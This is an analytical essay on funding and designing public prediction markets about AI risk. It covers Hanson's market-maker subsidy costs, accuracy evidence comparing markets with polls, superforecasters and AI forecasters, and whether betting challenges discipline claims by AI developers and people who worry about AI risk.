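The hardest choice is b. Berg and Proebsting (2009), who ran many such markets at Microsoft, call it "vexing" in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*. If b is too small, every trade moves the price sharply, and if it is too large, the price hardly moves and traders get frustrated. With b at $100,000, someone with $5,000 to spend can move the price only from 50% to about 52%. To correct the price, the researcher has to put up $91,600 and accept a one-in-five chance of losing it all, which few security researchers could afford. With b at $10,000, the same correction takes about $9,200,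 but the expected profit falls to about $1,900. Berg and Proebsting's solution was to start with a low b and raise it as money came in, while the market maker adjusted its own holdings to keep the price from jumping. Each increase raises the sponsor's maximum loss.

Changing the pricing formula would not remove this trade-off. Chen and Pennock prove that, for a fixed maximum loss, no market maker can offer more liquidity than another at every price. Compared with one alternative they examine, Hanson's market maker offers more liquidity near 50% and less near 0% and 100%. It therefore suits an evenly balanced question about a pass rate better than a contract on a rare incident.

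### Scores and canceled tests

The same program can trade a scalar contract using the same formula. In Hanson's version, one side pays *x* dollars and the other pays 1 − *x*, where *x* is a measured number between 0 and 1, such as a pass rate. Suppose the price opens at 50 cents with b at $100,000, traders push it to 73 cents, and the model passes 73% of its tests. The traders have paid about $61,600 for 99,500 contracts, which pay $72,600, so the sponsor loses about $11,000.

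Hanson also allows for rescaling the score. If nearly every model resists between 80% and 100% of attacks, the contract can pay nothing at 80% or below, $1 at 100%, and a proportionate sum in between. A trader who correctly raises the expected score from 90% to 95% can then expect to make about $13,100, instead of $1,700 on the full scale. But the price would no longer distinguish a score of 80% from a much lower one.

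For questions with more than two outcomes, the formula gains a term for each. This makes it possible to handle a developer who withdraws a model with one market, which is neater than listing two contracts side by side. The market's three outcomes could be that Model M passes, fails or never takes the test. An official could use the prices to work out both the overall chance of a pass and the chance of a pass if the test goes ahead. If all three outcomes open at the same price, the maximum loss is b ln 3, or about $109,900. Two separate yes/no markets with the same b could lose a total of about $138,600.

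### Paying for offers on a private exchange

The largest exchanges now do without such a program and use an order book, a list of the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes supplying these offers as a business that traders enter for profit. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, infers that a subsidized market maker is worth its cost while traders are scarce but becomes unnecessary once enough arrive. Busy exchanges still pay for offers, though. Bloomberg Law's *Jump Trading Poised to Gain Stakes in Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) reports that the trading firm Jump was to receive small stakes in both companies in return for supplying offers.

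A sponsor can pay for offers too. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, a market can have a daily pool of money that traders share according to how large their offers are and how close to the middle price. The exchange checks the order book at a random moment each minute. If offers within 3 cents of the middle price qualify, one 1 cent away earns four times as much per contract as one 2 cents away. Traders earn more by offering to both buy and sell than by doing only one. According to van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, anyone can now add money to a market's pool but cannot withdraw it.

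Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day, and less if either side of the order book was too thin for part of the period. A public sponsor would do well to copy that rule. Kalshi also holds auctions in which professional traders state the lowest payment they would accept for supplying offers, according to its *Liquidity Provider Program*. A government could find the going rate the same way. American exchanges submit such programs to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of event contracts, whose staff signaled closer scrutiny in August 2026 (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*).

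Little of this money has gone to questions about AI. In 2025 a Polymarket trader looked for donors to put up $55,000, enough to pay $30 a day on each of ten AI questions for six months. At the time, Polymarket was paying $5 a day on the question of whether AI would win a gold medal at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Under one of its reward programs, Polymarket set aside up to $300,000 in a single month for five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin.

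The trader, who admitted a financial interest in busier markets, warned that rewards work poorly when prices jump, because people with posted offers lose money. Prices seldom jump on long-range questions about AI, but they can on contracts tied to test results. If a passing score leaks while someone is offering to sell 500 contracts at 50 cents, that person loses $250, more than the whole $30-a-day pool pays out in eight days.

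Rewards of $30 a day for posting offers come to about $5,460 per question over six months. That would cover the maximum loss of a Hanson market maker with its liquidity parameter, b, set at about $7,900. The market maker would always quote a price and would cost nothing if nobody traded, while rewards can go to people whose offers nobody takes. However, rewards can be used on an exchange that already has customers, and they spare the government from betting against its own citizens. For a question about an obscure test result, the market maker looks like better value.

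### Play money and prizes

A sponsor can also have traders use points instead of cash. A market maker's losses in points cost nothing, so the sponsor can make b as large as it likes and spend its money on prizes. Using points also avoids the laws against gambling, which Hanson in 2003 called probably the main barrier to real-money markets.

Prizes are difficult to award because rewarding only the top trader encourages gambling. Suppose only the trader with the most points wins $10,000. A contract trades at 20 cents, and a trader who is far behind agrees that the chance is 20%. Buying the contract earns nothing on average, but staking everything on it multiplies the trader's points by five one time in five, which may be the only way to win. If several traders do this, the price rises above what any of them believes the chance to be. Berg and Proebsting warn that even publishing a ranking encourages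 such gambles. At Microsoft, they tried turning points into raffle tickets, so that traders did best by betting according to their beliefs, but traders were annoyed when people with few points won. They sometimes offered a large raffle prize and a small prize for the top trader as a compromise.

The US government has sponsored markets that didn't pay for performance. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two that were funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. DAGGRE, which covered foreign affairs from 2011 to 2013, had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time. It paid users only $3,000 a month, presumably in total. The organizers expected its successor, SciCast, which covered science and technology, to have about 3,000 users and 1,000 questions without paying users. The forecasting site Metaculus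 later offered $35,000 in prizes for a contest on AI and jobs, according to an employee's comment on *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*. The site also pays professional forecasters to take part.

In a real-money market, mistaken traders pay part of what well-informed traders win, and someone with strong evidence can stake more. If the sponsor offers prizes instead, it pays for everything, but an expert without savings can compete. Prizes are the cheaper way to start if forecasts made without cash at stake are about as accurate.

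### A budget for 50 questions

The costs below are for 50 yes/no questions a year, each open for six months. The expected losses assume that every market opens at 50% and closes at 80% or 20%, and that the closing prices are right.

| How the sponsor pays | One question | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker with b = $100,000, maximum loss | $69,300 | $3.47 million |
| Market maker with b = $100,000, expected loss | $19,300 | $960,000 |
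| Market maker with b = $10,000, maximum loss | $6,930 | $347,000 |
| Market maker with b = $10,000, expected loss | $1,930 | $96,000 |
| Rewards of $30 a day | $5,460 | $273,000 |

A new market should probably start near the lower value of b. Asterisk found that the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000 of trading in total. With b at $100,000, traders would have to spend more than that in one direction to move a price from 50% to 80%. A first-year reserve of about $350,000 would therefore be reasonable, with more available for questions that attract many traders. Nobody knows whether that is enough. Fradkin and colleagues say they have no good sense of how much sponsorship such markets need. In a proposal on Manifund, they describe a pilot that would estimate it, and they list too little trading, even with incentives, among the ways the project could fail.

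The table leaves out most of the running costs. The draft contract requires 200 secret scenarios. If each took an expert two days to build at $1,000 a day, one test would cost $400,000 before anyone ran it. Ten questions could share a test by covering several models and thresholds, so 50 questions would need five tests, or $2 million a year. A government that planned to run those tests anyway would not count this as a cost of the market, but it would still need people to write rules, check traders' identities, audit the tests and hear disputes. Ten of them at $200,000 each would add $2 million. Traders may also expect interest on their deposits, since Kalshi and Polymarket have begun to pay it, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). On these assumptions, the subsidy would be the smaller part of the total cost, and sharing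 each test among more questions would save more than lowering b.

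## How accurate the forecasts would be

Prizes can replace cash only if people forecast about as well without their own money at stake. Government platforms can't be used to test this, because none of those with a published accuracy record used real money. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which markets forecast well without cash. But Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that nobody knew whether real money and thousands of traders would make markets more accurate. The government record provides more evidence on whether a market beats asking people for probabilities and averaging the answers.

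### Markets and polls

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in forecasting world events. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned most of them to play-money markets or prediction polls. In a poll, each person states a probability and later receives a Brier score for accuracy, and a program combines everyone's answers. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season got a gift certificate, worth $250 in most seasons, regardless of accuracy.

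*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper by Atanasov and others, covers the first two seasons of the comparison, with more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll answers. Polls of people working in teams beat the market, however, once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the average for caution. Averages tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If the average is *p*, the correction replaces it with

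p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

The project set *a* to 1.5 for ordinary teams in its last season, which turns an average of 70% into 78%. Atanasov says that the polls' errors were 10 to 20 percent smaller than the markets'. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, when a forecast of AI risk would be most useful to an official.

Those markets used order books. In its last season the project switched to Hanson's automated market maker, and it also ran a separate market and a separate poll for "superforecasters", people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. Atanasov and colleagues score forecasts from 0 to 2, so the average scores below are half of theirs:

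| 136 questions | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Team poll | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The difference between markets and polls was too small to be statistically significant. The difference between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters was three times as large and clearly significant, even though the superforecaster groups were less than a third the size of the ordinary groups. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers beat the weighted and corrected poll of ordinary forecasters by 15%. Most superforecasters had either chosen their format or stayed in the one they knew, so the right-hand column is a weaker test of markets against polls than the left-hand one.

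A government would therefore gain more from recruiting good forecasters than from choosing well between a market and a poll. It can't choose who trades in a market open to everyone, although successful traders gain money and influence over time. But it can use the market to identify good forecasters. People who had earned superforecaster status by making play money in markets later did as well in a poll as those who had earned it in polls.

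The project also compared an order book with a market maker. It randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one or the other and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The market maker's prices were more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. Contracts on an obscure attack test would also have few traders, so this result directly supports paying for a market maker.

### The intelligence agencies' own market

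The market that American intelligence agencies opened on their classified networks in 2010 had thousands of participants, several hundred of them regular, and used points instead of money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared it with the agencies' written reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them as questions on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probabilities they implied, with one to four analysts assessing each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome than these estimates. If an event happened and a report implied a 60% chance of it, for example, the market's probability would typically have been about 71%.

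The five readers had also given their own opinions before and after reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, used those opinions to argue that the study had not really measured the reports:

| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The market | 0.188 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own opinion before reading | 0.194 |
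| Readers' own opinion after reading | 0.150 |

Individual analysts were as accurate as the market. After reading the reports, they scored better than the market, though that difference could be due to chance. Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defense research agency, also found that readers tended to interpret a report in line with what they already believed. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them.

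Mandel's objection is convincing as far as the reports go. The market may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests, because Stastny and Lehner took its prices early in each question, when the Good Judgment Project's markets also did worst relative to polls. If experienced analysts struggle to turn a report into a probability, ministers will too, but that is a reason to ask analysts for numbers, which doesn't require a market. Mandel proposes a trial that would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

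Two other platforms that serve officials are polls and don't use real money. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in 2020, collects forecasts from government staff. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American research institute, collects forecasts from the public on subjects that include AI policy. Neither seems to have published a comparison of its accuracy with a market's.

### Bets on test results

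Markets on whether scientific findings will replicate are the closest match to a contract on a laboratory test. A team repeats a published experiment under a fixed protocol, and researchers bet beforehand on whether the original result will hold up. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets for 41 psychology findings, in which researchers traded with the organizers' money. The price was on the right side of 50% for 71% of the findings, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers. The markets' advantage faded as results accumulated. When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four such projects in 2021, the markets were right 73% of the time, but survey answers correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as prices did (0.56 against 0.58).

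Nobody in those markets knew how the repeated experiment would turn out. With an AI model, the developer's staff might have a good idea of the result, because they run their own attack tests. The market price would be most valuable if it reflected what they know, but laboratory experiments suggest that it would do so only partly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Page and Siemroth on 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the information that every trader had but less than half of what individual traders held privately. The paper's own experiment used AI agents as traders, and they had trouble working out what other traders knew as the setting became more complex. A price on Model M might therefore mostly summarize published test results, which an official could get more cheaply without a market.

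Kalshi's COVID-19 contracts resembled a public market on AI risk in that they used real money and settled on official statistics. The contract on German cases that stood at 3 cents before Omicron would have had a Brier score of (0.03 − 1)², or 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible. One such result proves little, and few people foresaw a new variant, but Asterisk counts several big misses in the series. With about $8,000 of trading per contract, traders had little to gain from finding the errors.

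More trading might have improved accuracy. In Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, contracts that ran for 90 days or longer were more accurate when they had more trading. For shorter contracts, the relationship was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for a sponsor of six-month contracts on AI tests, although heavily traded questions may also be easier to forecast. Markets on useful subjects became more accurate until early 2025, then stopped improving. Asterisk also found too few matching questions to compare these exchanges with sites that don't use real money, so the claim that real money makes forecasts more accurate remains unproven in this analysis too.

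The broadest evidence is more favorable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million settled questions on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. Matching frequencies is also a modest standard. If 30% of all models pass a certain test, a forecaster who says 30% for every model will match the frequency perfectly without helping anyone tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

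### Forecasts about AI

Few forecasts about AI have been scored for accuracy. The best record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the experts had given only an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated the scores that models would reach on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge.

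Later forecasts have erred in the same direction, though by less. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI is now close. Extending the trend on a benchmark has been more accurate than judgment. According to Asterisk, the Forecasting Research Institute said in October 2025 that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, and by July 2026 the Institute found that several systems had probably matched them.

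Raising every forecast to correct for this would be a mistake, because all these questions were about what AI can do, while a contract on a pass rate is about whether a model refuses to do something. A more capable model might recognize more attacks, or it might carry out a harmful request more competently once an attack gets through. There seems to be no scored series of forecasts of attack-test results, from markets or anyone else, so nobody knows which way traders would err. Commercial exchanges haven't filled this gap. According to Asterisk, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI are settled by a site where users vote for the answers they like.

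Forecasts of AI incidents are even harder to learn from. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting skill run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. No such disaster happened. A forecaster who said 1% would have scored 0.0001, and one who said 5% would have scored 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, though one forecaster thought the disaster five times as likely. Finding out which estimate was closer would take many years or much more common incidents.

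Abaluck suggests a test that would produce the missing track record. Before any agency relied on AI forecasters with access to company secrets, those forecasters would have to beat superforecasters or markets at predicting things like release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. A public market on AI risk would list mostly the same questions, so the same outcomes could be used to score both the market and the AI forecasters.

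### The cheapest rival

AI forecasters now compete with both markets and polls, and reports of their accuracy vary widely. Much of the variation comes from what the AI was allowed to look up. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a study from September 2026, Li, Li and Cong gave six models only the wording of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Answering every question with the overall share that had settled as yes would have scored about 0.216, so the models had only a small edge. The study used models from 2025 without access to the news and didn't compare them with market prices, so it is weak evidence of how well a modern system that can search would do.

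AI systems forecast much more accurately when they can search for information. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of an AI model research a question separately, and another copy looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to resolve them. A formula then moves the answer away from 50%, because AI models, like averaged crowds, tend to be too cautious. On 64 markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). The market prices scored 0.111, but with so few questions, the system's lead over the market could easily be luck.

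The market was more accurate than the system on a larger set of questions. Alur and colleagues had the system forecast 322 markets on politics, economics and technology at five dates each. The market prices scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, where lower is better. The set included some lightly traded markets, since the researchers accepted any that had traded at least 5,000 contracts. With the smaller subsidy discussed above, where b is $10,000, a single trader who moved the price from 50% to 80% would buy almost three times that many.

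Tests on events that have already happened can overstate an AI's forecasting ability, because a search may turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed information about the outcome, and found that removing every suspect result barely changed the score. Even so, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, does not treat such tests as proof that AI now matches the best human forecasters.

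Contests on future events avoid that problem, and in 2026 their results suggested that the best AI systems and top human forecasters were about equally accurate. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, and the Institute lists it among its own caveats. But a contest with current human forecasters had a similar result. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, which was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the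 professionals had led by 20 points. The best individual forecasters are still human, and four of the ten professionals outscored every AI system.

Abaluck's June analysis used the same 2024 human scores but found that the best models only matched the median member of the public. To avoid rewarding a lucky winner, Abaluck chose the best model in each round by its results in earlier rounds. The finding probably differs from the Institute's mainly because the two counted different systems, a point Alexander made in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Ordinary models were well behind the professionals on Metaculus in May 2026, but those figures left out systems built for forecasting. By November, Alexander put ordinary models only about six months behind the specialized ones. An agency could therefore get forecasts about as good as a superforecaster team's for the price of some computing, as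 long as its questions resemble the ones in these contests.

Beating a market with real money is harder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost money, between 16% and 31%. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, the average loss over a month was about 1%, though one model never traded. These losses exaggerate how bad the forecasts were. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model whose forecasts matched the market's would still lose money if it kept trading, and some made hundreds of trades. The losses do show that general-purpose models in early 2026 did not forecast better than the market by enough to cover those costs.

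### What AI adds to a price

An official wouldn't have to choose between a market and an AI forecaster, because the AI can read the price. On 76 ForecastBench questions that came from forecasting platforms, Alur and colleagues found:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| AI with search, price hidden | 0.085 |
| AI with search, price shown | 0.075 |

On the tougher set of 322 markets, where the price beat the AI, the best mixture gave two-thirds of the weight to the price and one-third to the AI. For example, a market price of 60% and an AI forecast of 90% would give a combined forecast of 70%. This mixture scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone (lower is better). The gain is small, but it means the AI's forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

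*The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), examined 527 entrants to ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems. On questions from forecasting platforms, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it. ForecastBench's own models improved greatly when they were shown the price, but they would have scored even higher by simply repeating it. A specialized system from Cassi AI and the median superforecaster forecast came closest to beating the market.

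The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, as Dominus partly acknowledges. ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day forecasts are due, but shows them a price from ten days earlier. Even so, 204 of the 273 entrants on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price. Many of these "prices" also don't come from real-money markets. Of the four platforms that supply the questions, only Polymarket uses cash.

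The best AI systems can improve slightly on an accurate market price, but an ordinary one is likely to make it less accurate. A thinly traded contract on an attack test may not have an accurate price. Its traders would probably use AI forecasters, and in that case the agency would learn nothing from the price that it couldn't compute itself. The subsidy would be worthwhile mainly for attracting people who know something that no AI can look up, such as a researcher who has spent a month attacking the model.

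### Measuring the difference

Scores depend on how hard the questions are, so the ones above are not a target for a public market on AI risk. If a model really has a 62% chance of passing, even a perfect forecaster can expect a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. Contracts with thresholds close to a model's likely result will often be this uncertain, and a market in them could score worse than Polymarket even if its prices were exactly right. A fair comparison with rival forecasters requires scoring them all on the same contracts.

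Hanson's market maker makes it easy to see how much traders improve on an AI forecaster. If the sponsor opens each contract at the AI's estimate, its losses measure the improvement. Suppose the AI's estimate is 70%, traders raise the price to 80%, and the market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $10,000. If the model passes, the sponsor loses 10,000 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or about $1,300. If it fails, the sponsor gains 10,000 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about $4,100. If the sponsor comes out ahead over many contracts, its traders were making the forecasts worse, and it could close the market and keep using the AI.

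It might take years to learn whether a government-run market on AI risk was more accurate than a poll. In the last season of the IARPA tournament, the difference in accuracy between one market and one poll had a standard error of about 0.007 over 136 questions. Markets and polls differed by 0.0075 on average that season. If contracts on AI tests varied as much, a true difference of that size would take about 470 contracts to reach twice its standard error, or more than nine years at 50 contracts a year. A difference as large as the one between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters would take only about 53 contracts, or roughly a year. Both periods would be longer because contracts that share a test tend to succeed or fail together.

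## Whether stakes improve public claims about AI risk

A market on AI risk could improve public debate even if its prices were no more accurate than a poll. At present anyone can say that a new model is safe, or that AI will probably kill everyone, and few people go back years later to check. Supporters of betting expect a standing market to make such claims more precise and more modest, because others could make money by betting against a false claim, and a speaker who refused to bet would look insincere.

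### From science to punditry

Hanson first made this argument about science. In the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls working, before the World Wide Web existed, with people who hoped it would improve public conversation by making criticism easier to find. Hanson began to doubt that criticism would be enough and turned to betting. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Hanson complained that universities reward researchers for being popular and eloquent rather than right. Hanson also complained that once a question matters to policy, as missile defense and the greenhouse effect did then, the media turn to the scientists most prone to hyperbole.

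Hanson's remedy was a market on each disputed question, with odds that newspapers would report as the current consensus. One of the paper's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930. Suppose Wegener had offered bets at odds implying at least a 20% chance that later geologists would accept the theory. To lower those odds, colleagues who called the theory impossible would have had to bet enough against it, not just ignore or ridicule it. Hanson also proposed that it should no longer be rude to ask people who dispute the odds whether they have bet in proportion to their wealth and "the fuss they are making".

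Another of Hanson's examples counts against the argument. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather, bet against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the official British forecasters. Over six months Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month. William Hill had to change its odds because it was losing money. The forecasters, who were losing nothing, still refused to take his theory seriously or make even token bets. A company or ministry that never trades in a market on AI risk would be in the forecasters' position.

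The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the argument its slogan in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). He was defending Nate Silver, who had offered to bet on his presidential election forecast while writing for the New York Times. The newspaper's public editor disapproved. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes Tabarrok's reply that the newspaper should bet part of Silver's salary for him, at the odds his forecast implied. It would pick the side at random and tell him which one only after the election, so that he would have no reason to want either candidate to win.

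Tabarrok expected this blind bet to make Silver care about accuracy, and it would, because honest forecasts would reduce his risk. Suppose the forecast is 90% and the bet covers 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens. Silver gains or loses $1,000 if it happens and $9,000 if it doesn't, depending on the side the paper picked. Because the side is random, his average gain is zero however bad his forecasts are. But his average squared gain or loss is proportional to his Brier score, so honest forecasts keep the swings small, which is enough of an incentive for anyone who dislikes risk. A government could use the same scheme for officials who publish forecasts of AI tests, since it would give them no reason to hope that a model fails.

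In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok says that the prospect of a bet makes people think more carefully and speak more precisely. The claim about precision is convincing, because two people can't bet until they agree on terms. But the precision comes from writing down the terms, which would work without any money at stake.

### Challenging people who fear AI

Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, colleagues of Tabarrok and Hanson at George Mason University, have used the argument against people who warn of an AI catastrophe. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the stock market falls a long way. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to enrich the economy but sees a small chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers therefore thinks that betting against the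 market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the options would pay and people could still spend the money. Because so few worriers buy the options, Cowen suspects that, deep down, they expect things to turn out all right.

Whether the options are a good buy depends on numbers that Cowen leaves out. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, or about 1% a year, and thinks such a catastrophe has a 50% chance of starting with a market crash that leaves time to collect. The chance of a payout from AI is then 0.5% a year. If $10,000 of options would pay $500,000 in such a crash, they are worth $2,500 more to this person than to someone with no fear of AI. That may not cover the seller's profit margin, so someone could sincerely hold this view and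 still reasonably decline. For someone who put the yearly chance of such a crash at 5%, the options would be worth an extra $25,000, and refusing them would be harder to explain.

Many people who worry about AI risk have also made the investments that their beliefs imply. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says that people concerned about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The people who should bet against them are those who think AI is a bubble. Yglesias concedes that it is a little embarrassing for the worriers to invest so much like optimists.

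Strange Loop Canon, a blog on technology and finance, started out closer to Cowen's side. It points out that a worrier who never bets on a crash must believe both that the danger is real and that other investors won't notice it in time, since public alarm would move prices well before the end. But it eventually accepts that people who can't say when or how a disaster would happen have very little they can bet on. That is a fair defense of their refusal to trade, though it also means that a market can't discipline what they say.

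Caplan prefers direct bets. He pays the pessimist in advance, since nobody can collect after the end of the world. He made the first such bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to cause human extinction. By Caplan's account, nobody else would take the bet for nine years. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Greg Colburn accepts $250 and agrees to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030.

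These terms suit very few people. Ignoring interest, Colburn should expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 50%. Someone who thinks the chance is 10%, or who fears a later date, should turn the offer down. Caplan's lack of takers is therefore evidence that few people expect the world to end within four years, which is a much narrower claim than saying few people really fear AI.

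### Challenging the companies

A company's claim that its model is safe is easier to challenge than a claim about risks decades away, because the test is only months off and everyone involved can expect to be around to collect any winnings. Suppose the developer of Model M, the invented model in the draft contract, announces that the model "reliably resists attacks" while the market gives it a 62% chance of passing the June test. A reporter can ask why the company doesn't buy contracts that pay out if the model passes.

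The company might well buy, and its purchase would prove little. With a market maker whose liquidity parameter, b, is $10,000, raising the price from 62% to 90% takes about $13,400. If 62% is the right probability, the company expects to lose about $2,800 of that, a small price for a headline reporting a 90% market forecast that its model will pass. A critic who still believes 62% could push the price back by staking about $3,700, with an expected profit of about $2,800. Hanson intended such trades to correct the price, but the company can afford to repeat its purchase many more times than most critics can afford to reply.

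In Hanson's 1990 paper, a fictional food manufacturer wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly, but finds that betting against the evidence loses money to anyone who knows better, including its own employees. It eventually accepts the odds and starts work on a safer product. The story assumes a busy market with experienced speculators. Education Next's *Injecting Truth Serum into Education Policy* notes that a trader who bet $30 million on Donald Trump in 2024 supplied only 2% of the money behind Trump on Polymarket. In a market on an obscure attack test, however, $13,400 might be most of the money.

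If the company doesn't buy, that also proves little, because its lawyers may forbid it and its staff to trade on a test whose likely result it knows from its own experiments. A government that wanted to hold developers to their claims could instead ask each one to publish a probability before every test and then score the answers. This would create a public record of each developer's accuracy without requiring it to trade.

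### Reasons to refuse a bet

Individuals also have good reasons to refuse. Some object to gambling, and some have employers who object, as Silver's did. A graduate student who has found a flaw in a model may not have $3,700 to spare. *Some points on betting* adds that well-known people receive so many belligerent or offbeat challenges that answering them all would be exhausting. Others decline because the proposed bet doesn't match their claim. For example, a researcher who warns that AI agents will become hard to control hasn't predicted the score in the June attack test.

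An audience could learn more from someone's refusal to bet if most people accepted bets. In an exchange reproduced by Econlib (2013), Caplan says that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth". But if nearly everyone refuses, the people who are right must be refusing too, and an audience can't tell them from the people who are wrong.

Donors could fund the bets. Education Next's article proposes giving 1,000 people accounts of $10,000 each to bet on whether education policies will work, at a cost of $10 million. Half would be specialists and half people with good records in other betting markets. For AI, the specialists could be security researchers. Under the proposal, bettors could keep any winnings. If they kept only their winnings, someone with no information would do best to stake the whole account on a coin flip, since the donor would bear the loss. Letting people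 keep what they don't bet would fix this, but the donor would then be paying many of them not to bet.

A bet can also mislead an audience, because some traders are hedging. An engineer who owns shares in the company that makes Model M might honestly say that the model will probably pass and still buy "no" contracts as insurance. Anyone who saw the trades would think the engineer was lying. Tabarrok mentions that the blogger Noah Smith once made opposite bets with two people, arranged so that he could not lose, and each of them thought he was a fool. Tabarrok argues that such cases are rare because most bets concern something that no other asset tracks. That is less true of AI tests, because the developer's staff, investors and customers all stand to gain or lose money depending on the result, and they include the people who know most about the model.

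Cowen has long doubted that small bets show what people think. In the 2013 debate on Marginal Revolution, he compared them to cheering for a sports team and said that how people spend their money and time is better evidence. By that standard, someone who leaves a well-paid job to work on AI safety has already staked far more than $10,000 a year, which weakens Cowen's own challenge to people who worry about AI risk.

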